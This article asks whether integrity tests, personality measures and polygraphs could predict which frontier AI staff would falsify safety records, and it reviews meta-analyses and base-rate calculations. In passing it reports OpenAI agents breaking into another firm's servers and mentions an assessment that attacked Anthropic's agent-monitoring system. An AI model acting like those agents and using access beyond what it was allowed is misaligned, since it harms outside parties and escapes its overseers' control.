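# Can personnel screening predict which frontier AI staff will cut safety corners?

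## What counts as cutting a safety corner?

Cutting a safety corner means knowingly skipping, weakening or misreporting a step that exists to prevent harm, usually to save time or serve a goal. Personnel screening is any assessment of a person that an employer uses to decide on hiring, access or promotion, including checks repeated during employment. Companies and governments have long used it to keep out thieves and spies. Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, face the further risk that staff will cut safety corners. No known study has followed AI staff from a screening score to their later safety conduct. Most of the evidence on whether screening could identify such people comes from other occupations, and its value depends on how closely the misconduct there resembles a safety shortcut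 at an AI company.

### Which staff decisions affect safety

Frontier AI developers train a model, test it, use it internally, and then decide whether and how to offer it to outsiders. The internal stage can last weeks or months. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which the company's staff had access to for at least six weeks before its public announcement in April 2026.

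Safety depends partly on routine work. Some employees run evaluations, which test what a model can do, including dangerous things such as breaking into computer systems or helping to make a biological weapon. Others investigate, escalate or dismiss the flags raised by software that monitors AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) for behavior that looks harmful. Charnock, Williams and colleagues want independent inspectors to check whether staff escalate and review these flags properly (*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, 2026). Managers and committees rely on evaluation results when they approve releases, as *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes. Engineers also review code that AI models have written, or let it through unread. Delaney and colleagues ask developers to disclose how much of this code enters production systems without human review.

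Suppose that two days before a launch, an engineer is waiting for a dangerous-capability test to finish. The model has attempted about two thirds of the tasks and failed them all, which is reassuring on this kind of test. The engineer expects it to fail the rest too, so she records the test as passed without telling anyone it is unfinished, and the launch goes ahead on time. Nobody asked her to do this, she has stolen nothing, and she may well be right about the remaining tasks.

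### Four kinds of conduct

The same false entry could come about for quite different reasons, and the reason determines which research on screening is relevant to it.

An employee paid by a foreign government might enter the false pass so that a defective model is released. That would count as harm to the employer, as would theft, espionage and other sabotage. Psychologists use a broader term, counterproductive work behavior, for conduct that harms the employer or colleagues, including milder conduct such as absenteeism.

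The engineer in the launch example breaks a rule to serve her employer. *When Employees Do Bad Things for Good Reasons* (Umphress and Bingham, 2011) calls this unethical pro-organizational behavior: unethical acts that employees commit intending to benefit their organization, its members, or both. An act is unethical if it violates society's laws, values or standards of proper conduct, so falsifying a safety record qualifies but breaking a trivial house rule does not. Bugdol and Pokrzywa (2024), who reviewed the literature on such behavior where it lowers quality, list falsified documentation and hidden quality errors among its forms. *Moving Beyond Initiative* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2021) states explicitly that the definition depends on motive, not results. The engineer's act would still be pro-organizational if the launch went badly and cost the company a fortune.

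An engineer who misreads a dashboard and sincerely believes the test has finished has not cut a corner, though the records look the same as if they had. Wang and colleagues give the example of a salesperson who sells a defective product, which meets the definition only if the salesperson knows about the defect. *Research on the consequences of employees' unethical pro-organizational behavior* likewise excludes carelessness. Honest errors can still be serious. Delaney and colleagues cite at least two incidents in which Anthropic accidentally trained models against their own written-out reasoning, which may make that reasoning a less reliable guide for human monitors. A questionnaire about honesty would be a poor way to prevent such mistakes.

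The head of the launch might instead decide to release the model without the test, and the engineer might truthfully record that management had waived it. She would then be carrying out a risky decision that her superiors made. Executives do make decisions of this kind. The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) reports that OpenAI executives told worried employees that tests had to move as quickly as possible to keep a release on time. Screening the engineer would not prevent such decisions. A company would have to screen its executives, who are usually the people who commission the screening.

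Serving the employer is harder to separate from obeying it than these cases suggest. Wang and colleagues argue that much unethical pro-organizational behavior happens under pressure, whereas earlier researchers treated it as something employees choose freely, without a leader's order. They collected 120 cases from 102 people in China, through interviews and an online forum, and classed 76 as compulsory and 44 as voluntary. That proportion deserves little weight because one of the forum questions asked people whether they had ever been forced to do something immoral for their organization, but the distinction is useful. An engineer who knowingly makes a false entry because she fears for her job if the launch slips is still cutting a corner, but part of the cause is a situation that did not exist when the company hired her.

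An act can also have more than one motive. *Research on the consequences of employees' unethical pro-organizational behavior* excludes acts that satisfy personal desires, but the raters in Wang and colleagues' study listed wages as the motive in 22% of their cases, more than any other motive. The engineer may want both a successful launch and her bonus. For predicting who will cut corners, her act counts as rule-breaking for the employer as long as helping the launch is a real part of her reason.

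Most screening was developed to prevent harm to the employer. Companies adopted integrity tests, questionnaires meant to predict dishonest or rule-breaking conduct at work, largely to reduce theft by staff. Governments grant or refuse security clearances to protect secrets, and insider threat programs look for employees who may misuse their access. In AI, Delaney and colleagues describe insiders who misuse, steal or maliciously alter a company's models, with motives that include personal grievance, misguided ideology and espionage for a foreign power. The engineer doesn't fit any of these descriptions, and a background check that looked for such motives would probably find a committed employee with a good record. Academic research long had a similar focus. Bingham told BYU News that most work on workplace ethics concerned people who siphon off funds or sabotage bosses and colleagues.

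Existing personnel tests may still be useful here. The same general disregard for rules might lead people both to steal and to falsify test records, in which case a test that predicts theft would partly predict falsification. Evidence about theft cannot show whether it does, so this would have to be studied directly.

### The vocabulary of prediction

Four terms from the study of testing recur in any discussion of that evidence.

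The criterion is a measure of the later behavior that a screening test is supposed to predict. For the engineer, it might be whether the test results she records over the next two years match the computer logs.

Validity here is the correlation between a screening score and the criterion, from 0 (no relation) to 1 (perfect prediction). If engineers with worrying scores falsify records no more often than their colleagues, the validity is 0.

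The base rate is the share of a group who will do the thing in question. If 10 out of 1,000 engineers falsify a safety record in a given year, the base rate is 1%.

A false positive is a person whom screening flags but who would not have cut a safety corner. An example is an engineer who loses a job offer because of her screening score but would have waited for a safety test to finish.

A test's validity is specific to the criterion it is used to predict. A vendor might truthfully report that scores on its questionnaire have a respectable correlation with stealing from the till, but those scores might not correlate at all with signing off unfinished evaluations.

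### What a real test of prediction would need

To find out whether screening predicts safety shortcuts, a researcher would need scores collected before the conduct occurred. Later scores are contaminated, because an investigation changes how people answer questions about honesty and how their colleagues rate them. The employer would also have to keep the scores out of its hiring decisions during the study, because a company that rejects everyone with a bad score can't find out what those people would have done.

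The researcher would then need a record of later conduct that people with different views of the company could accept. Whoever decides which acts count as shortcuts should not know the screening scores, or a low score will bias their judgment of ambiguous cases.

Testing a screen would also require enough cases. If 500 people at a developer do safety-relevant work and 1% of them falsify something in a year, there are only five cases. If a reviewer decides that one was a misunderstanding, a fifth of the evidence is gone. Rarity also limits the correlation between test scores and the act. If scores follow a bell curve and 1% of staff commit the act, even a test that ranked every offender above every other employee would show a correlation of only about 0.27. At a base rate of 10%, the maximum is about 0.58. A low correlation could therefore come from a weak test or from the rarity of the act,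 and telling which takes many more cases than one company is likely to produce. Several developers would probably have to pool their records over several years.

### Why shortcuts seldom reach a record

The launch example shows the main difficulty, which is that a shortcut can be hard to detect. The engineer's shortcut consists of a record in which everything appears to be fine. Someone would have to compare it with the logs to notice a problem, and nobody has a reason to do that unless the model later does harm, which it never will if she was right about the remaining tasks.

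Colleagues who do notice the behavior may not see it as misconduct. In Purdue University's *When helping crosses a line*, Umphress, one of the two researchers who coined the term, says the behavior is hard to study because employees tend to experience it as being a good teammate. It often takes the form of softened numbers, selective reporting or bad news that someone pretends to have forgotten to mention. Organizations sometimes reward the result because the target was met and the client stayed.

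Companies keep some records of breaches. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reproduces a passage from OpenAI's safety framework that commits the company to track and investigate potential noncompliance, whether staff report it or it comes to light in other ways. A log of these cases is the nearest thing to a ready-made criterion. But it would include only what somebody noticed and chose to report, and the same assessment found no guarantee of anonymity or protection from retaliation for those who do. Many entries for one team could reflect carelessness or just a greater willingness to report.

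Outsiders have had little chance to build a better record. Independent evaluators have mostly tested models through external interfaces before release, which reveals almost nothing about how staff handled them. According to Charnock and colleagues, the first assessment from inside a frontier developer took place in March 2026, when an employee of the evaluation group METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own agents. In a second assessment, evaluators spent six days on site at OpenAI. Both assessments examined AI systems, not employees' conduct. Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous access to staff, documents and infrastructure, and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to hosting such evaluators. If those evaluators routinely compared test records with logs, they could produce the kind of criterion a prediction study needs.

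The volume of incidents is also a problem. *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents* (Mills, 2026) describes the scale of what OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers are now sorting through. An incident is not itself a shortcut, and it would take a separate inquiry to decide whether any one of them happened because someone knowingly skipped a step.

Without records, researchers ask people what they would do or approve of. McHugh, Duane and Aamodt, in *AI, Uncertainty and Unethical Pro-Organizational Behavior (UPOB)*, gave 201 employed people in the United States three stories about AI products, each with two questionable decisions. In one story, a startup skips part of its testing to meet a launch date, and respondents said whether they agreed with keeping the deadline even though it meant short-changing the tests. Of the respondents, 35% supported at least one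 of the six decisions, though overall they supported only 11.9% of the decisions. These stories are closer to the launch example than theft is, but they are still a poor stand-in for the criterion, because respondents judged somebody else's decision, anonymously and with nothing at stake. McHugh, Duane and Aamodt also call the respondents technology professionals, but to qualify they needed only to have a job, use technology more than once a day and meet a few basic requirements such as fluent English.

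### Why staff may disagree about what counts

Even with a complete record, people could disagree about what counts as cutting a safety corner, because frontier developers have no common standard for how much risk is acceptable. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* lists the consistent use of such criteria across companies as an unsolved problem. The written rules also change within a single company. The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its main safety policy, committed the company to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic replaced the policy with a substantially different one in February 2026 (GovAI, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*), and by July it had reached the current version, 3.4 (Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy*, 2026). A three-year study would therefore have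 to judge each act by the rules in force at the time.

Staff also differ over the underlying danger. Mills (2026) drew on more than two dozen sources for *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. They described employees who no longer believe that their companies' strongest unreleased models can be released safely. Some insiders think the problem is fixable, and others want to stop training new models altogether. Someone who wants to stop training may see an approval that followed every procedure as cutting a corner, while a colleague may consider it careful work and think another week of testing would only be for show.

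Hindsight makes it harder to judge fairly whether someone cut a corner. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that, weeks before OpenAI's agents broke into another firm's servers, the company's on-call staff judged that an alarm did not require them to stop a test. If nothing had followed, few people would now question that decision. A fair criterion has to be based on what the person knew at the time, which is much harder to establish than what happened next.

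To compile a record that both camps would accept, a researcher would have to count only cases in which a safety record is false or a required step is missing, and the person responsible knew it. The engineer's entry meets this criterion whatever one thinks of the model she was testing. But the criterion excludes summaries that play down bad results, alarms that someone closes a little too quickly, and cursory code reviews, which are probably more common shortcuts.

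## Do integrity tests predict misconduct at work?

Employers can buy ready-made integrity tests, and researchers have compared the scores with employees' conduct in well over a hundred studies. Sackett's *Integrity Testing for Personnel Selection* traces the early tests to the polygraph industry of the 1960s and 1970s. Publishers later broadened the tests from theft to counterproductive work behavior in general. Two large meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, found that the tests predict such behavior to some degree, but they differ on how well. In both, how well the tests predict misconduct depends heavily on who reports it.

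### What applicants have to answer

Overt tests have an obvious purpose. Applicants say how common they think theft is, how harshly employers should punish it, how easy it would be and which excuses for it they find reasonable. A typical question might be whether a cashier who borrows $20 from the till and returns it the next morning should lose her job. These questions are based on the assumption that people who steal tend to see stealing as normal and forgivable. Some tests also include questions about the applicant's own past thefts or other illegal acts.

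The purpose of personality-based tests is less obvious. Their questions concern traits such as dependability, thrill-seeking, hostility and trouble with authority, so an applicant might have to say whether she enjoys taking chances or often argued with her teachers. Publishers give these scales many names, including "wayward impulse" and "organizational delinquency". Ones, Viswesvaran and Schmidt (1992) suspected in *Meta-Analysis of Integrity Tests* that the scales all measure the low end of one broad trait, conscientiousness.

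A less common type, the conditional reasoning test, looks like a logic exercise. In Sackett's example, applicants read that American cars have become more reliable and choose the best explanation. One option is that carmakers used to know less about building reliable cars. Another is that they built bad cars on purpose to sell more repair parts. Both are possible, but in theory, people who habitually see hostile motives in others tend to choose the second and are more likely to engage in misconduct.

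Employers use all these tests to lower average misconduct in a workforce. According to Sackett, the case for them depends on whether staff selected with a test misbehave less than staff selected without it. A test can meet that standard and still misjudge a great many individuals.

### Two meta-analyses

Ones, Viswesvaran and Schmidt published the first comprehensive summary, *Comprehensive Meta-Analysis of Integrity Test Validities* (1993), after writing a longer report for the US Defense Personnel Security Research Center. They contacted the publishers and developers of 43 integrity tests used in the United States and gathered 665 validity coefficients, covering about 576,000 data points. Most of the coefficients were unpublished, and some came from computer printouts that had never been written up. About three quarters came from service industries, especially retail.

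The average validity for all kinds of misconduct was .47, but that figure combines studies of very different quality. The average was .56 in concurrent studies, where researchers test people and measure their conduct at about the same time. It was .36 in predictive studies, where researchers test people first and measure their later conduct, which is what employers need to know about.

Ones and colleagues considered the best evidence to be predictive studies of job applicants in which someone other than the applicant recorded the misconduct. In those studies, overt tests had a validity of .39 for broad misconduct, which includes absence, lateness, disciplinary trouble and rule-breaking as well as theft, but only .13 for theft alone. Personality-based tests had a validity of .29 for broad misconduct, based on 62 studies and nearly 77,000 applicants.

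Some of the other figures are hard to believe. Among current employees who took an overt test and reported their own broad misconduct at about the same time, the correlation between the two was .99 after statistical corrections. The test and the self-report may be almost the same measurement, since some overt tests include questions about past misdeeds.

Nearly every number in this debate depends on the corrections. An unreliable measure of conduct makes any real relationship look weaker than it is. If two supervisors often disagree about the same employee, even a perfect test could not match both of their ratings. Researchers therefore divide the observed correlation by the square root of the measure's reliability, a number from 0 to 1 indicating how consistent the measure is. If the observed correlation is .25 and the ratings have a reliability of .52, the corrected correlation is .25/√.52,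 or about .35.

Van Iddekinge, Roth and colleagues (2012) re-examined the question in *The Criterion-Related Validity of Integrity Tests* because of complaints about lax methods and the field's reliance on unpublished data from companies that sell the tests. They included only studies that met professional standards for validating tests and that predicted the behavior of individuals, which left 104 studies with 134 separate samples. The observed correlation between integrity test scores and counterproductive work behavior was .26, or .32 after correction.

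| What researchers compared scores with | Ones and colleagues | Van Iddekinge and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| All measures of misconduct | .47 | .32 |
| Employees' own reports | .58 | .42 |
| Records and other people's reports | .32 | .15 for records, .11 for other people's reports |
| Job performance | .34 | .15 |

The columns are not strictly comparable, because Ones and colleagues also corrected for range restriction, which raises the numbers. In both columns, though, the tests look much better at predicting misconduct when the people who took them report it themselves.

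The difference is large in practice. Suppose scores and conduct both follow bell curves. At a validity of .42, an employee in the worse half of the scores has about a 64% chance of also being in the worse half for conduct. At .15, the chance is about 55%, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

Part of the gap probably comes from candor. An employee who is frank enough to say on a test that stealing is sometimes excusable may also admit on a survey that he has stolen. An equally dishonest but more guarded colleague gives the acceptable answer on both. The two sets of answers then correlate even if the test is a poor predictor of who steals. Ones and colleagues defended using admissions as a measure of misconduct, citing research on juvenile delinquents that found a correlation of about .50 between what people admit and what they do. A correlation of that size still leaves plenty of room for candor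 to inflate the results.

Records, by contrast, understate the correlation, because thieves who are never caught count as honest employees. Recorded offenses are also often rare, which lowers the correlation further. The true correlation for ordinary workplace misconduct is therefore probably between .15 and .42.

Neither measure would capture a shortcut like the engineer's false pass, because it would not appear in her file and she is unlikely to admit it on a company survey.

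### The dispute of 2012

The second meta-analysis drew two critical replies. Ones, Schmidt and Viswesvaran (2012), in *Integrity tests predict counterproductive work behaviors and job performance well*, objected that it covered only part of the available evidence and counted scales that were not integrity tests. They also criticized how it handled range restriction and said it failed to separate overlapping influences, such as the type of test and the source of the misconduct data.

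Van Iddekinge and colleagues had found a validity for job performance of .27 in studies by test publishers and .12 in studies by others. Ones and colleagues also disputed the suggestion that this gap reflected commercial bias. They replied that it can have other causes, and they have a point. For instance, publishers might have better access to large employers that keep careful records. But a buyer should still give more weight to the lower figure, because it comes from people who had no test to sell.

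The publishers replied in *Test Publishers' Perspective on "An Updated Meta-Analysis"* (Harris, Jones and colleagues, 2012). They alleged coding errors, questioned the corrections and complained that the meta-analysis ignored that employers normally use the tests alongside other tools. They also wanted it to include other evidence, such as studies that track losses across a business unit over time.

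The last of these demands is weak because if theft falls at a chain of stores after it adopts a test, the test may have helped, but so may new cameras or a new manager. Ones and colleagues had conceded much the same in their 1992 report, writing that company-wide reductions in losses are not convincing evidence on their own that a test works in selection.

Van Iddekinge, Roth and colleagues (2012), in *The Critical Role of the Research Question, Inclusion Criteria, and Transparency*, defended their strict standards for including studies by going back to the older evidence. Only about 30% of the studies they could obtain from the 1993 meta-analysis met those standards. Some types of study they had excluded gave suspiciously high results, with corrected validities of up to .80 where the criterion was a polygraph examination. They also maintained that the decisions their critics questioned made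 little or no difference to the results.

The journal published *On Reconciling Conflicting Meta-Analytic Findings Regarding Integrity Test Validity* (Sackett and Schmitt, 2012), a review by two psychologists who had written neither meta-analysis. They compared the two on the strictest evidence, which came from predictive studies of applicants that did not rely on self-reports. They concluded that the choice of studies, the statistical corrections and chance were all unlikely to explain the disagreement. They could not find the cause because neither team had documented every number that went into its averages.

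The dispute did not overturn the finding that integrity test scores are related to misconduct. In their reply, even the publishers treat the 2012 results as confirmation that the two are meaningfully related. Both databases also show a gap between self-reports and outside measures. Nobody has settled how well the tests work in real hiring. That would probably require publishers to release their original studies, which they have had a commercial reason to keep private.

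### Why the job-performance estimate fell

Later re-estimates have focused on job performance, usually measured by supervisor ratings. This is a poor proxy for honesty, because a supervisor may give an excellent rating to someone who meets every deadline by skipping checks. The debate is still useful for judging the numbers that vendors quote.

For years the standard validity estimate for integrity tests was .41, which came from the 1993 meta-analysis and was repeated in an influential 1998 summary of hiring methods. *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) argues that researchers had overestimated the validity of many selection methods. *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) lists a revised estimate of .31 for integrity tests, compared with .42 for structured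 interviews, which ranked first.

Their argument concerns range restriction. Suppose a company hires only applicants with high test scores and then checks whether the scores predict performance. Scores vary little among the people hired, so the observed validity is lower than it would be among all applicants. Researchers adjust it upward to compensate.

The adjustment makes sense if the company used the test to choose those employees, but in a concurrent study it normally did not. The employees got their jobs on other grounds and took the test afterward, so their scores usually vary almost as much as applicants' scores would. Researchers had routinely applied adjustments from predictive studies, where the narrowing can be severe, to concurrent ones. About 80% of the studies in these meta-analyses were concurrent, so the error inflated many estimates.

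Critics dispute how large the error was. Ones and Viswesvaran pointed out in 2023 that cognitive tests show similar observed validities in both kinds of study, which suggests similar narrowing in both. Sackett's team rejected that inference in *A reply to commentaries on revisiting the design of selection systems*, partly because researchers use the labels for the two kinds of study loosely.

For integrity tests, however, this dispute explains almost none of the fall from .41 to .31, which came from averaging two conflicting estimates. The older figure came from predictive studies of applicants, where an adjustment is appropriate, and recalculating it with a better formula raised it slightly, to .44. The revised figure is the average of .44 and an estimate of .18 from the stricter 2012 database. Nobody has reconciled these two estimates, and the true value could well be close to either.

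Validity also varies between workplaces. Sackett and colleagues give a standard deviation of .20 around the mean of .31, which implies a validity of roughly .05 or less in about one workplace in ten. An AI developer could be one of those workplaces and would need its own study to find out.

Later work has not replaced the estimate. The 2023 update revised the estimates for some other methods but left integrity tests at .31. *Insights From an Updated Personnel Selection Meta-Analytic Matrix* (2024) includes them among six methods that an employer might combine, again to predict job performance. Combining methods improves prediction, which supports the publishers' complaint about judging their tests in isolation. Sackett and colleagues calculated an average validity of .47 across combinations of up to five predictors. But that figure is also for predicting job performance, so it does not show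 that a combination would identify someone who falsifies records.

### Honesty-Humility and the bribery game

Psychologists have also looked for a general trait behind dishonest conduct. Personality research long relied on the Big Five traits: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness to experience. A newer model, HEXACO, adds a sixth trait, Honesty-Humility, which covers sincerity, fairness, modesty and a lack of greed. People who score high on it tend not to exploit others or bend rules for their own gain, even when they are unlikely to be punished. Agreeing with the questionnaire item "I would get a lot of pleasure from owning expensive luxury goods" lowers the score.

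*A meta-analysis of the relations between personality and workplace deviance* (2019) compared the traits in both models. Honesty-Humility was most strongly related to workplace deviance, which largely overlaps with counterproductive work behavior. Conscientiousness and agreeableness came next. Honesty-Humility is therefore a natural candidate for screening, although a questionnaire about greed and fairness raises the same doubts about self-reports as an integrity test does.

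*Does moral commitment predict resistance to corruption?* (Tanner, Linder and Sohn, 2022) reports an experiment that avoids part of that problem because it recorded what people did when money was at stake. The researchers surveyed 225 students at a French business school about their values and personality. About three weeks later, the students played an anonymous bribery game in a computer lab. Each was randomly assigned to be a "private citizen", a "public official" or "another member of society".

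A citizen could offer an official a bribe of between 1 and 20 units for a favor worth 16 units. Offering cost the citizen 1 unit and accepting cost the official 5, to represent the risks and effort. A bribe of 6 units therefore left the citizen 9 units ahead and the official 1. Every successful bribe took money from the other members of society, who could do nothing about it. The students kept their winnings, at one euro for every three units.

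Among the 152 students who had a decision to make, 79% of those playing citizens offered a bribe and 83% of those playing officials were willing to take one. Citizens and officials earned a little over €12 each on average, on top of a €10 fee for attending, while the bystanders earned €5.54.

Honesty-Humility had a correlation of only -.16 with taking part in bribery. The correlation was similar (-.17) for a measure of moral outrage, in which students read about bribes at work and rated how blameworthy, outrageous or acceptable they were. Agreement with statements such as "one should never sacrifice integrity, whatever the benefits" had almost no relationship with behavior (-.04). This last result should concern employers, because it is easy to get job applicants to agree with such statements.

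Tanner and colleagues conclude that Honesty-Humility mattered for offering bribes and moral outrage for accepting them. The claim about Honesty-Humility is shaky. Its estimated effect was nearly the same for students playing citizens, who could offer bribes (-.295), as for those playing officials, who could accept them (-.256), and the estimate for citizens was not statistically significant at the 5% level. With 76 students in each role, and only 16 citizens who refused to offer a bribe, the experiment was too small to establish a difference between the two roles.

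The game also paid people to enrich themselves at a stranger's expense, which is the behavior Honesty-Humility describes. Suppose the engineer in the launch example has modest tastes, treats her colleagues fairly and would never take a bribe. She could score very well on this trait and still record a false pass because her team has worked on the launch for months. Her bonus might also tempt her, and an employer might then learn something from her score, but only about that part of her motive.

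### What happens when applicants fake

Applicants have a reason to give the answers an employer wants. Sackett reports that people score substantially better on overt or personality-based tests when researchers instruct them to fake their answers. Conditional reasoning tests are harder to fake, but only while test-takers do not realize what the questions are for.

Real applicants distort their answers. *Faking by actual applicants on personality tests* combined 20 studies in which the same people took a test once as applicants and once with little at stake. Their scores as applicants were moderately more flattering and varied slightly less.

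Exaggerated answers make an integrity test less predictive only if some people exaggerate more than others, because equal exaggeration would leave their ranking unchanged. *Individual Difference Variables and the Occurrence and Effectiveness of Faking Behavior* (Buehl and Melchers, 2017), a paper on faking in job interviews, cites earlier research on students in which low Honesty-Humility was the most consistent predictor of impression management. If the same holds for questionnaires, the people employers most need an honesty test to identify are also the most likely to fake their answers.

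Loy, Christiansen and colleagues, in *Personality Test Validity Differs Between Low‐Stakes and High‐Stakes Employment Settings*, compared how well personality tests work in the two settings. The average validity was .13 across 215 samples with high stakes, such as job applications, and .17 across 20 samples with low stakes. In a comparison of matched studies, the gap was much wider, at .12 for high stakes and .27 for low stakes. They attribute the lower validity under high stakes to faking. Some of the gap may instead arise because studies of applicants often have to wait months to measure conduct, while studies of current employees can measure test scores and conduct at the same time.

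Integrity tests can still be useful when applicants fake their answers. Ones and colleagues noted that scores in their database predicted later misconduct even though the applicants had every incentive to lie. *Faking on personality assessments in high-stakes settings* (Dunlop, Xia and Anglim, 2025) similarly concludes that faking makes personality tests in general less valid but leaves them some useful predictive power. Employers should still discount any validity figure that a vendor obtained from volunteers or existing staff.

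### Would the tests work on AI staff?

Most of this evidence comes from shops and other service businesses, and very little from jobs like those at a frontier AI developer. Only 21 of the 443 misconduct coefficients that Ones and colleagues collected came from studies clearly about highly complex jobs. The average for those was .68, which surprised the researchers because it was higher than for simpler jobs. They speculated that people in complex jobs have less supervision and so more opportunity to misbehave. The average is based on 2,246 people, and Ones and colleagues did not break it down by whether the misconduct data came from self-reports, which inflated many of their other results. It is a reason not to assume that the tests fail on skilled staff, but it doesn't support a much stronger conclusion.

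Frontier developers select their staff intensely, but selection for ability alone should leave enough variation in honesty for a test to detect. In the studies that Ones and colleagues cite, integrity scores have almost no correlation with mental ability, so highly able engineers should vary in honesty about as much as anyone else. Selection would narrow that range only to the extent that references, background checks or interviews already remove less honest applicants.

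A more serious difficulty is that such people can see through the questions. Almost anyone can find the safe answer to an overt question about theft. Personality-based and conditional reasoning tests depend more on hiding their purpose, but a curious engineer can read the published research on how they work. Buehl and Melchers describe a study of another hiring questionnaire, about applicants' past experiences, in which more able applicants were less likely to fake but better at it when they did. In their own studies of interviews, they found no evidence that ability made faking more effective. So AI staff could certainly fake their answers if they wanted to, but it is uncertain whether they would do it better than other applicants.

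The biggest obstacle is that AI staff face different temptations. Sackett distinguishes misconduct that people initiate for motives such as greed or thrills from misconduct in response to perceived mistreatment, such as revenge. An engineer who records a false pass to save a launch fits neither category. She could truthfully give reassuring answers to questions about theft and still falsify the result.

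A general disregard for rules could still lead people both to steal and to falsify safety records, and rule-breaking belongs to the broad category of misconduct that integrity tests predict best. *Clusters of general counterproductive behavior and associated personality profiles* (2026), which draws on more than 1,200 studies, finds that personality plays a substantial part in aggression, theft, dishonesty and similar conduct at work and elsewhere. But the personality profiles fall into several distinct clusters, so one associated with theft may not be associated with another kind of misconduct. Most of the acts studied are again ones that harm others for the offender's own benefit.

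A developer could try to write a better test by asking about safety work instead of theft. Applicants might estimate how often engineers sign off unfinished evaluations, or say whether a two-day delay justifies skipping the last few tasks. The record of overt tests is discouraging, however. They were written largely to predict theft, but they predict it much less well than they predict general bad behavior. Undetected theft may explain some of the difference, but Ones and colleagues calculated that even if theft records were very unreliable, correcting for this would raise the validity only from .13 to about .20. A single kind of act appears to be harder to predict than a general pattern. Falsifying a safety record is also a single kind of act, and it is even harder to detect than most theft.

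For a rough estimate of how well integrity tests predict safety shortcuts, the validity of .15 that Van Iddekinge and colleagues found for employee records is therefore a better starting point than the .32 or .47 for misconduct overall. The true figure is probably lower, because those records mostly cover conduct that harms the employer. We can only guess how much lower, and the validity could be zero for an engineer who breaks a rule out of loyalty to her team.

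## How many people would be flagged wrongly?

How often a company will be wrong about individual employees depends on how many people it flags and on the base rate, as well as on the validity of .15.

### A company with 5,000 staff

Suppose a frontier AI developer gives an integrity test to all 5,000 staff and flags the 500 with the worst scores. The test has a validity of .15, the figure from the 2012 meta-analysis for misconduct in employee records. Assume that the scores and the tendency to cut corners are jointly normal, meaning that each follows a bell curve and a fixed correlation links them. Anyone whose tendency exceeds a threshold will cut a corner, and the base rate sets the threshold.

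If the base rate is 10%, 500 of the staff would cut a corner, and about 76 of them would be among the 500 people flagged. On a bell curve, the worst-scoring tenth, who are the people flagged, average 1.755 standard deviations (the usual unit of spread) from the mean. Multiplying by the correlation of .15 puts the group's average tendency to cut corners only 0.26 standard deviations above the company average. The 10% of staff who would cut a corner are those more than 1.28 standard deviations above the company average, or 1.02 above the flagged group's average. The flagged group varies almost as much as the whole company, with a standard deviation of 0.99, so a table of the normal distribution puts about 15.2% of the group above that line.

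The other 424 people flagged would not have cut a corner, and the test misses another 424 who would. The same steps give the other rows below. An exact calculation with the two-dimensional curve gives the same whole numbers.

| Validity | Base rate | Would cut a corner | Flagged correctly | Flagged wrongly | Missed | Found by flagging 500 at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| .15 | 1% | 50 | 9 | 491 | 41 | 5 |
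| .15 | 10% | 500 | 76 | 424 | 424 | 50 |
| .15 | 30% | 1,500 | 198 | 302 | 1,302 | 150 |
| .32 | 10% | 500 | 113 | 387 | 387 | 50 |

The test does better than random selection in every row, but each row leaves the company with a serious problem. If the conduct is rare, false positives far outnumber real cases. At 1%, the company would wrongly suspect 491 people to find nine offenders. If the conduct is common, a larger share of the flags are right, but the company misses most offenders. At 30%, even a perfect test would miss 1,000 of the 1,500 offenders, because the company flags only 500 people. To catch half of the offenders with this test, it would have to flag about 2,150 people, about 1,400 of them innocent.

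Even if the validity doubled to .32, the figure for all measures of misconduct combined, more than three quarters of the flags would still be wrong.

Nobody knows which base rate applies to AI staff. It may be closer to 1% if only outright falsification counts, like the engineer's false pass, and could conceivably be 30% if the definition includes closing an alarm a little too quickly.

The 1% row may understate the test's accuracy. It uses .15 as the correlation between scores and an underlying tendency, but studies of records often correlate scores with whether an act occurred, and that kind of correlation is lower when the act is rare. If .15 were the correlation with the rare act itself, the underlying correlation would be about .56 and the test would find roughly 30 of the 50. Even then, about 470 of the 500 people flagged would be innocent.

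### The polygraph as a screening tool

Employers and governments faced this problem long ago with the polygraph, or lie detector. The machine records breathing, heart rate, blood pressure and sweating while a person answers yes-or-no questions. In the most common version of the test, the examiner compares reactions to the relevant questions with reactions to comparison questions, which are designed to make nearly everyone lie or feel unsure. A stronger reaction to the relevant questions counts as a sign of deception.

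American companies once gave four million polygraph tests a year, 70 to 80 percent of them to job applicants, according to estimates on the legal website FindLaw. After a 1988 law barred most private employers from doing this, many turned to written integrity tests. By 1990, about 6,000 organizations were giving up to five million of those a year.

Government agencies kept using the polygraph. The Department of Energy, which runs the US nuclear weapons laboratories, began screening staff with it in March 1999, after intelligence suggested that China had stolen weapons secrets (Congressional Research Service, *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*, 2009). The first program covered about 800 people, and Congress soon ordered an expansion to 13,000. Scientists at the laboratories objected that the test had no sound basis. In 2001 Congress told the department to revise the program in light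 of a scientific review already under way.

The National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, published that review as *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003). Its committee found 57 studies good enough to estimate accuracy. All of them concerned specific incidents, usually mock crimes, and only four imitated screening by asking general questions after the incident. Just one field study directly addressed the accuracy of screening job applicants, and it was flawed. The committee concluded that tests about a specific incident can distinguish lies from truth well above chance but far from perfectly, and that screening is almost certainly less accurate.

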